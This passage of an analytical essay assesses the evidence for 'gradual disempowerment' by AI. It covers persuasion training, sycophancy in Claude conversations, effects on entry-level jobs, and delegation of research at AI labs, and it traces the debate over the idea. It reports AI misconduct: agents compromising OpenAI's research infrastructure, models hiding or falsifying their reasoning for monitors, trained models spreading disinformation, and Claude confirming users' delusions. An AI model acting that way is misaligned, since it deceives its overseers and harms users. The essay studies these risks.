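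The increases are less dramatic in absolute terms. The largest, 188.6 percent, was a rise from about 2 posts in a hundred containing disinformation to about 5. Success and dishonesty also did not always increase together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but beat the untrained model's pitches only 50.5 percent of the time, which is almost no improvement.

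Simulated customers might not behave like real ones, so El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. This suggests that what the model learned about persuasion also works on people, at least for electronics. El and Zou didn't run a similar test for campaign statements or social media posts.

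Scott Alexander popularized "Moloch" as a nickname for competition that destroys things all the competitors value. But the experiment is better evidence for Christiano's argument about proxies than for Critch's argument about competition. The competing messages in training came from the same model, and no company could lose its business to another. A monopoly that trained its advertising software on customers' reactions would get the same result. Competition matters because it gives companies a reason to do this kind of training, but the experiment did not test that effect.

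The results also don't show that honest companies would disappear, which the arguments of Critch and Hendrycks require. If a trained seller wins 56 percent of customers, an untrained one keeps 44 percent. Whether the gap then grows depends on how many customers feel cheated and whether regulators fine the trained seller.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sycophancy can also harm people in individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper.

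The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if Claude confirms their delusion that the government is plotting against them. An AI model rated the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

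| What the raters found | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted view | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | about 1 in 5,600 |

The other two kinds of severe potential for disempowerment were rarer than the first but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Software conversations made up roughly 40 percent of all use.

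In some cases, Claude told people who believed they were being stalked that they were right, treating technical glitches and social media posts as proof. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent the messages and regretted it immediately because the words didn't feel like their own.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. When there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, approval was well below average, partly because those signs often included regret. When a user had adopted a distorted view of reality, approval was above average. Christiano's slow-failure argument depends on this difference between harm that users can see and harm that they can't. A company that trained its models on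 such ratings would make the unseen harm more common.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They measured this in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the mix of users who rate conversations may have changed. If Claude made fewer coding mistakes, for instance, fewer programmers would have complained, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. But a change in topics can't explain the whole rise, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

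The rates are rough. The AI rater came within one level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation that a human rated moderate and the AI rated severe counted as a match. The true rate of harm could be higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The study also has no human comparison, and nobody knows how often friends tell people that their exes are narcissists.

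A larger problem is that Kulveit and colleagues predicted a different kind of disempowerment. By the study's definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is empowered. So is a bus driver who has lost her job to a machine, knows why, and can do nothing about it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 scenario is more permanent and structural. They suggest that the two kinds could be connected, because people working with AI might outcompete people working alone, even if their work no longer reflects their values. The data don't test this, because the researchers couldn't follow anyone from a conversation into the workplace.

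### What AI systems prefer to read

One prediction in the cultural part of the 2025 argument is that ideas and styles will spread because they suit machines. The first relevant experiment slightly predates the argument. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Jan Kulveit, asked language models to choose between products, or between scientific papers, based on descriptions written by humans or by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models mostly chose the items that AI had described. The researchers warned that AI systems with the power to make economic decisions might discriminate against humans in general.

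Models might favor such text because each prefers its own writing, or because they share the same preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the experiment and found a preference that the models had in common, but no detectable extra preference for a model's own work. This fits the cultural argument better than self-preference would, because a style that every company's model favors can spread beyond the model that produced it.

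The economic harm might be small. If shopping agents chose a listing written by AI over an equally good one written by a human 60 percent of the time, a potter who writes her own descriptions would make 40 of every 100 such sales instead of 50. She could get the ten sales back by asking a chatbot to rewrite her listings, which costs almost nothing, and she would still own the pottery and keep the money. But once every potter had done this, hardly any human writing would be left on the site, so culture would change more than anyone's income.

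Rewriting can also change what people say. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked Google's Gemma model to improve people's posts on controversial topics, such as 400 posts about feminism. They didn't ask it to change anyone's opinion, but the average position shifted detectably on every topic. The shift was in favor of the subject on every topic except atheism.

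Oddly, models that expressed a positive opinion of atheism when asked still tended to shift posts against it, so a company couldn't have found this bias by asking its model about atheism. This supports the 2025 claim that AI can change culture without anyone intending to manipulate people. However, the shift in favor of abortion weakened and even reversed as the researchers made the text placed before the request more conservative. Whoever writes the hidden instructions for a popular writing tool could therefore influence millions of posts, which would concentrate power in human hands.

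The posts came from an existing dataset, so their writers had no chance to reject the edits. More importantly, although these three studies show that machines favor some kinds of text and change the text that passes through them, none shows a harmful idea spreading because it no longer needs healthy human believers. Testing that step, the most distinctive in the argument, would require following an idea over many rounds of copying and checking what happened to the people who adopted it.

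### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence about work, using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. The comparison controls for changes that affected a whole company. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed. The losses were mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

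Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a similar pattern in résumés and job postings from about 285,000 American companies. Those that adopted AI came to employ fewer junior workers than those that didn't, mostly by hiring fewer rather than firing more.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), however, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on their earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Both findings could be right, since an average over workers of all ages can hide losses among beginners. Other events could also explain the decline that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. The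 decline remained when they left those companies out, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out others.

A few months before the payroll study, Drago and Laine predicted that companies would stop hiring juniors first. The prediction was specific and fits the American data well, but it concerns automation, which Critch and many optimists also expected. Although a 23-year-old who can't find work as a programmer has less bargaining power than she hoped for, her government still needs the taxes she will pay in some other job.

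A broader measure is the share of output that goes to workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 54 percent for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from a series that measures something different, so the six-point gap does not show a decline. Most of the fall in the Bureau's series came in the decade after 2000, long before companies could have replaced workers with chatbots.

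A stable labor share wouldn't be very reassuring either, because in Korinek and Suh's wage example the share hardly falls until machines do most of the tasks.

### Delegation at the AI companies

AI companies have handed over more work to AI than almost anyone else, and some publish figures. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by the fall of 2025 and 75 percent a few months later, and human developers reviewed the results.

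OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, AI agents in the company's research division worked fewer hours in total than the humans did. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

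This shows extensive delegation, but other evidence in the same report suggests that people were still in charge. They set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to release a model. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

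The next month, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) similarly found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with AI writing most of the code, since a person can steer a change without writing it. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Either the situation changed quickly or the lab's leaders describe a larger contribution from AI than its own measurements show.

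The 88 percent figure doesn't show how much control engineers have, because an engineer who rejects a flawed design and one who approves 200 changes in a morning both count as involved. The boards in Critch's story also stayed involved at first, by holding meetings. A better measure would be how often reviewers catch mistakes planted on purpose, and whether that rate falls as the amount of code grows. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures that companies could track, including experiments on how well oversight works and records of how researchers spend their time. According to the paper, there is little data on how automating AI research affects oversight.

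Another way to test control is to try to stop something. In Christiano's story, military leaders learn that they have lost control when they give an order and nothing happens. In July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the system it used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The computers stopped, so people at the company could still interrupt the work. The incident was closer to a small takeover scenario than to gradual disempowerment, because the agents had broken through security rather than made people unnecessary.

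A second restriction did less to slow things down. On August 7, OpenAI limited work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used for training and experiments with models of Astra's class fell by 59 percent. But a shift to other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. By these figures, their total use of computing power fell by only about 2 percent.

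This resembles Critch's robust agent-agnostic process, in which others take over when one participant drops out. It is a modest example, because OpenAI had restricted one model and wasn't trying to reduce the total. Researchers with idle computers found other uses for them. But the same thing might happen on a larger scale if a government limited only the most dangerous model, or only one company.

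Consumers have also started to delegate tasks to agents. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts that a user connects. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a competing agent, in a month and a half. That figure doesn't show what people let the agents decide. Someone who has an agent reorder their usual coffee loses no influence over what companies sell. But if the agent also chooses the brand, and has the same bias toward AI-written descriptions, coffee companies have a reason to write for agents instead of people. Consumers would then have slightly less influence over what companies sell, although they would still be paying for all of it.

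### The observation that is still missing

None of these studies shows an institution serving people worse because it needs them less. That causal link is central to the 2025 argument, but it still rests mostly on the history that Kulveit and colleagues started with and on evidence from oil states.

The closest case in the company reports is small. OpenAI writes that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. In 2026, attendance fell because researchers were asking AI agents instead, and one team canceled its sessions. The company needed those people less for that job, so they spent the time improving other systems. Economists would recognize the pattern, since people have usually moved to other work when machines took over a task. The 2025 argument is about what happens when there is no other useful work to move to.

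Governments and companies still depend on human work almost everywhere, so the argument doesn't predict much neglect yet. The lack of neglect so far is therefore little evidence for or against it, and someone who waits for direct evidence may get it only after people have lost much of their leverage.

Partial tests are possible before then. Suppose two similar counties each lose a call center with 2,000 jobs. One gets a data center that pays as much in tax as the call center and its workers did, while the other gets nothing to replace the lost revenue. If both counties cut bus routes and adult education, the second may simply have run short of money. The first could still afford the services, so its cuts would be much better evidence that officials had lost a reason to provide them. If the first county kept its buses running, perhaps because former call center workers still voted, that would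 support Davidson and the other critics.

Comparing one pair of counties wouldn't be conclusive, since a new mayor or a bad winter could also explain a cut. But data centers are opening in many places and local governments publish their budgets, so researchers could compare dozens of such counties without waiting for AI to replace most workers.

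## 2025–2026: whether old ideas were given a new name for a new moment

A skeptic could dismiss the 2025 paper as a new name for old ideas without disputing any of its arguments. Krueger had already written about lost trade leverage, Korinek and Stiglitz about bidding wars with machines, and political scientists about oil states. These ideas had lacked a large audience, but there was one by January 2025. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that mostly did as they were told, which made a sudden machine revolt harder to imagine. On this view, "gradual disempowerment" gave researchers who had built careers on existential risk the catastrophe they needed, one that could happen even if AI kept behaving well.

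This charge combines a claim about originality with a claim about motive. The authors' treatment of their predecessors bears on both.

### What the authors acknowledged

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge most of the work they drew on. They quote Critch and Russell's description of the production web at length and write that it "matches ours". In their conclusion, they present their argument as a generalization of earlier work that had looked at AI's effects on the economy or on culture in isolation. That claim is fairly modest and mostly accurate, although Kasirzadeh had already connected harms across several domains.

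"Gradual Disempowerment" gives other predecessors less credit. It cites the 2020 report by Critch and Krueger for urging researchers to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting, but doesn't mention the report's argument about trade leverage, which is the part closest to the paper's own argument. Its reference list includes three works by Critch but not the 2021 post that introduced the production web. This omission matters because the comments on that post contain the best-known objection to the whole argument, that aligned AI would warn its owners in time. The paper doesn't directly answer the objection, although its acknowledgments include Shulman, who had made a version of it in those comments. When Greenblatt raised the objection again in 2025, he linked to the replies from 2021.

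Kulveit and colleagues also misread Christiano. They wrote that he had argued sudden disempowerment was unlikely, but the passage they quoted from his post ends in "sudden breakdowns". A reader pointed out that Christiano was mainly arguing against a takeoff so fast that AI surprises its own creators. Christiano did think people could lose control suddenly once everyone knew that AI was powerful. Duvenaud accepted the correction and promised to fix the summary. The mistake made Christiano's account look more like the 2025 paper than it is, so it understated the paper's originality rather than exaggerating it.

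In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's two lead authors, objected to another misreading in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. Some readers had taken the paper mainly as a warning about competition, and possibly as an elaboration of what Christiano called greedy patterns, which spread by expanding their own influence. Douglas wrote that society already contains such patterns without machine learning, and that they can be greedy without competition. He added that technology, such as some drugs, can make people self-destructive even if nobody gains a competitive advantage from it.

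These answers don't establish much originality. Christiano had compared the greedy patterns in machine learning to those in economies and ecosystems, so he knew that society already contained them, and addictive drugs were already familiar. Douglas gives a better defense elsewhere in the same list, where he summarizes the concern as a need to align civilization before it becomes much more powerful and stops needing us. Christiano's post doesn't include the idea that civilization could stop needing us.

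Krueger's and Kulveit's earlier work makes opportunism less likely, but it also makes the ideas look older. Krueger was writing about lost leverage in 2020. Kulveit was commenting on Christiano's post in 2019, and his research group on complex systems, at Charles University in Prague, dates from 2022. People who worked on a problem for years before it drew wide interest aren't opportunists for continuing once it does. But a rise in interest is better evidence that circumstances have changed than that the ideas are new. If opportunism played a part, it probably had more effect on who paid attention to the arguments than on who made them.

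### Did the remedies change?

The remedies proposed in the three accounts differ, and so do the problems each would leave unsolved. If the 2025 account had only given the older idea a new name, its remedies should have been the same.

| Account | Main remedy | What could still go wrong if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | Intent alignment | Owners and rulers with obedient AI neglect people they don't need |
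| Critch, 2021 | Better rules and bargaining, so that competition does less harm | A monopolist or a ruler without rivals does the same |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Measuring and protecting human influence, and "ecosystem alignment" | People see their influence shrinking but can't agree to stop it |

Measurement is the most practical of the 2025 proposals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, researchers could track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people, and for the state, how complicated legislation has become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand it.

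Neither Christiano nor Critch had proposed anything so specific, but the proposal faces the problem that Christiano described. If a government fined any company that let AI make more than half of its major decisions, the company could have a manager click "approve" on everything the AI recommended. The official share of decisions made by AI would fall to zero, but the manager would have no more influence than before. Douglas lists this danger among his open questions.

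The proposed limits on AI have precedents. Kulveit and colleagues would restrict what AI systems may own, much as Korinek and Stiglitz had suggested forbidding people to sell land to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues would also tax AI revenue and use some of the money to subsidize human participation in important industries, which resembles Critch and Krueger's wish to keep people economically relevant. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company or country can gain by evading it.

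Their caution about democracy is more distinctive. They doubt that letting citizens vote directly on more questions would necessarily serve them better in the long run, because it would make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes. Someone who thought the problem was only bad measures or fierce competition would have no particular reason to worry about this.

"Ecosystem alignment" is the most ambitious idea and the least developed. It means keeping human values and agency intact in a whole system of interacting people, institutions and machines. Douglas argues that giving individuals more power wouldn't be enough, because a healthy democracy has not only a constitution and courts but also citizens who want them, and who learned to want them partly from those institutions. He hopes for a branch of game theory that can describe agents made up of other agents. It might explain,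 for example, why the US Constitution hasn't led to the centralization of power.

Douglas expects this to be extremely hard, and his best guess is that people will have to wait for early, aligned AGI systems to solve it. If he is right, the most distinctive remedy proposed in 2025 depends on first achieving alignment, the remedy proposed in 2019. Duvenaud also wrote that gradual disempowerment might be a subset or extension of the alignment problem, since AI systems aligned with one person or organization would at some point start working on it for them. The research agenda changed along with the name, but alignment research remained just as necessary.

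### What followed the paper

The January version's title presented the paper as an examination of systemic risks, while the ICML version's title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, stated a conclusion. ICML accepted it as a position paper, a category for arguments rather than experimental results. Its acceptance therefore shows that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, but doesn't add to the evidence for it.

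Douglas thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the proposed research projects on gradual disempowerment in 10 to 20 hours, and promised comments on the first ten one-page plans submitted. Seven had arrived by the time of a later note. One project would simulate hundreds of interacting AI agents to see which ideas spread among them and why, which could help test the paper's claims about culture. Another would study historical cases, such as Norway's avoidance of the usual problems of oil states and the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy.

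Duvenaud described two further projects to Rob Wiblin. Deger Turan, a co-author and the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud was helping to train a language model only on text from before about 1930. Researchers could test ways of getting such a model to predict the headlines of 1940, check the predictions, and then use the best method to ask a current model about 2035. This would be a sensible way to test long-range forecasts, although a method that works for the 1940s might do badly in a world where human work has lost its value.

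Four of the authors also organized a workshop in July 2025. Its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists cooperative AI and mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to good outcomes) among the fields the workshop would draw on. Both are close to what Critch recommended in 2021.

In the keynote, the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, reported that Carlsmith usefully distinguished two kinds of alignment tax. One is the familiar cost of developing and deploying an aligned system, and the other comes from the values themselves. An AI salesperson that refuses to lie may lose some sales to one that lies, however cheaply its developers aligned it. This second kind is a better argument for Krueger's perpetual tax than the cost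 of checking new systems, because it would remain even if checking became free.

*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* announced a second workshop for December 2025 in San Diego, with Anton Korinek on the draft program. The third, in Berkeley in May 2026, gave particular attention to political economy, and its announcement included the question of how political systems can adapt to a world where humans are no longer necessary. Duvenaud listed Critch and Christiano among the speakers, and Christiano's topic was "A typical, reasonably-good future". Christiano's presence does not confirm that an old idea has merely acquired a new name, because researchers also attend workshops to discuss ideas they think are wrong or incomplete.

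None of the three workshops had "gradual disempowerment" in its title. One co-author later explained that they preferred names that pointed to something people should understand, even though the paper's title would have been easier to use as a brand. This is some evidence against the suspicion that they were mainly promoting a label.

Other people adopted the term "gradual disempowerment". Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments' habit of attending to visible crises instead of hidden structural risks can itself make disempowerment irreversible. This adds to Clarke's 2020 explanations of why society might respond too late, but it isn't a separate reason for institutions to stop serving people.

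Some of the money went to a related concern, extreme concentration of power, which Davidson and other critics had considered more likely than a loss of power by humanity as a whole. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered grants that would typically start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year.

### The problem left over after alignment

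The claim about motive depends on whether worries about takeover had faded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came close to describing the 2025 paper as an answer to what he had been calling the "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, in Phase 2 they have to keep control of the future while AI becomes better than they are at nearly everything. He welcomed the paper because he had been trying to make a similar argument for some time with little success.

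However, Mowshowitz didn't think Phase 1 was over. In the same discussion, he wrote that things could go horribly wrong in faster and more dramatic ways first. Kulveit and colleagues' argument was also conditional. They asked what could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated betrayal, but didn't argue that either had become unlikely.

Duvenaud's career fits the suspicion best of any co-author's. Before he turned to the future of civilization, he led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models were aligned. But he told Wiblin in August 2025 that he was still very worried about AI systems escaping human control, and he considered research on that older problem massively underfunded. He thought the most likely future was one in which people go some way toward gradual disempowerment and then fail at alignment, or lose control in a much faster takeover. Another co-author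 was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a takeover more likely, much as races between companies do.

AI takeover was also widely discussed in 2025. In April, about two months after the paper, a group that included Scott Alexander published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario with one ending in which AI systems kill nearly everyone and another in which people keep control of AI but a small committee holds much of the power. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both works received far more public attention than the gradual disempowerment paper, so that paper can't have filled a gap that takeover had left in public debate.

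A narrower version of the suspicion is more plausible. One commenter on the paper imagined a future in which existing training methods appear to solve alignment, no catastrophe follows, and AI soon dominates the economy anyway. Anyone who already thought that future likely would naturally find gradual disempowerment more interesting than takeover. Skorburg (2026) made this connection openly in *Will AI Harm Us?*, arguing that AI systems are, for now, too unreliable for a takeover, and that the greater worry is that making them reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around them. That argument appeared in October 2026, nearly two years after the paper, so it can't explain why the paper was written.

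The reception among AI safety researchers also suggests that they were not looking for a replacement. One supporter of the work complained that the community had been surprisingly unreceptive. Another reader thought that only 1 to 10 percent of AI safety researchers should work on the problem, reasoning that the rest of society would eventually notice people losing their jobs and influence but might never get a chance to respond to an AI system that suddenly turned on it. The supporter did think slower stories had a practical advantage, since many people find them easier to believe and they might therefore build political will. That is a fairly respectable motive for using the argument if the argument is sound.

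### Who might take over the name

Richard Ngo, who had criticized the logic of Christiano's breakdown, predicted that people would misuse the term "gradual disempowerment" and decided not to use it himself. He thought Christiano's writings had been valuable but had also given intellectual cover to safety work at AI companies that would never be adequate for much more powerful systems. He expected the new term to appeal to people who were uncomfortable with the idea of takeover but still wanted to count themselves as working on AI safety.

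He had a precedent from 2019, when Vox covered Christiano's post with a headline about how an AI disaster wouldn't look like the *Terminator* films. Ngo thought that Vox had misread the post and that it played down robot armies even more than Christiano had.

A co-author of the paper replied that this didn't match his experience so far. He had found that several groups preferred not to think about the problem, including people who expected AI to kill everyone soon and people who wanted a particular company to win. He added that gradual disempowerment was not an especially convenient idea for someone at an AI company who wanted to justify ordinary product work. Ngo answered that he wouldn't expect much misuse yet, since the people involved in 2025 were mostly sincere and already worried about takeover.

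Another participant feared a different kind of capture, in which people who care only about present-day harms could adopt the name and draw money and attention away from the larger danger. Because the process is gradual, anyone discussing it has to talk about its early stages, which are fairly small harms of this kind. At worst, one political party could adopt the cause and the other could oppose it.

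A useful test is whether a harm makes itself harder to reverse. If hiring software unfairly rejects a qualified nurse, that is a real injustice, but nurses can still sue, complain to their representatives or take their skills to another hospital. If hospitals no longer need nurses, all of these options become weaker. The first case is a harm from AI, but only the second is a loss of leverage. The word "disempowerment" is already being used more broadly, and two of the paper's authors contributed to this when they joined the study that measured disempowerment in individual conversations with Claude.

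### When the alarm returned

In late 2026 the older fear became urgent again. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

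If gradual disempowerment had only been a substitute for takeover, interest in it should have dropped as alarm about takeover grew. There is little sign of that so far. In October 2026, after AI systems had already been involved in serious security incidents, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience. Its headline suggests how little the idea had spread in 21 months. The feature is weak evidence that interest has held up, since alarm about one AI risk can increase coverage of all of them, and it appeared five weeks before the Axios report. Too little time has passed since that report to show whether interest will last.

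The alarm is also a practical reason to consider both dangers together. Some employees and researchers have proposed keeping the most capable models inside the companies that build them. This could stop criminals from misusing the models, although an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It could also give a few companies abilities that nobody else has and leave everyone else dependent on the products those companies choose to sell.

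Douglas had described a similar trade-off in 2025. He guessed that moving AI development into a single nationalized laboratory would reduce racing, and therefore the risk of misaligned AI, but might make a coup more likely and leave citizens with less power over the state. A government that considered only AI takeover might nationalize development without noticing that loss of power.
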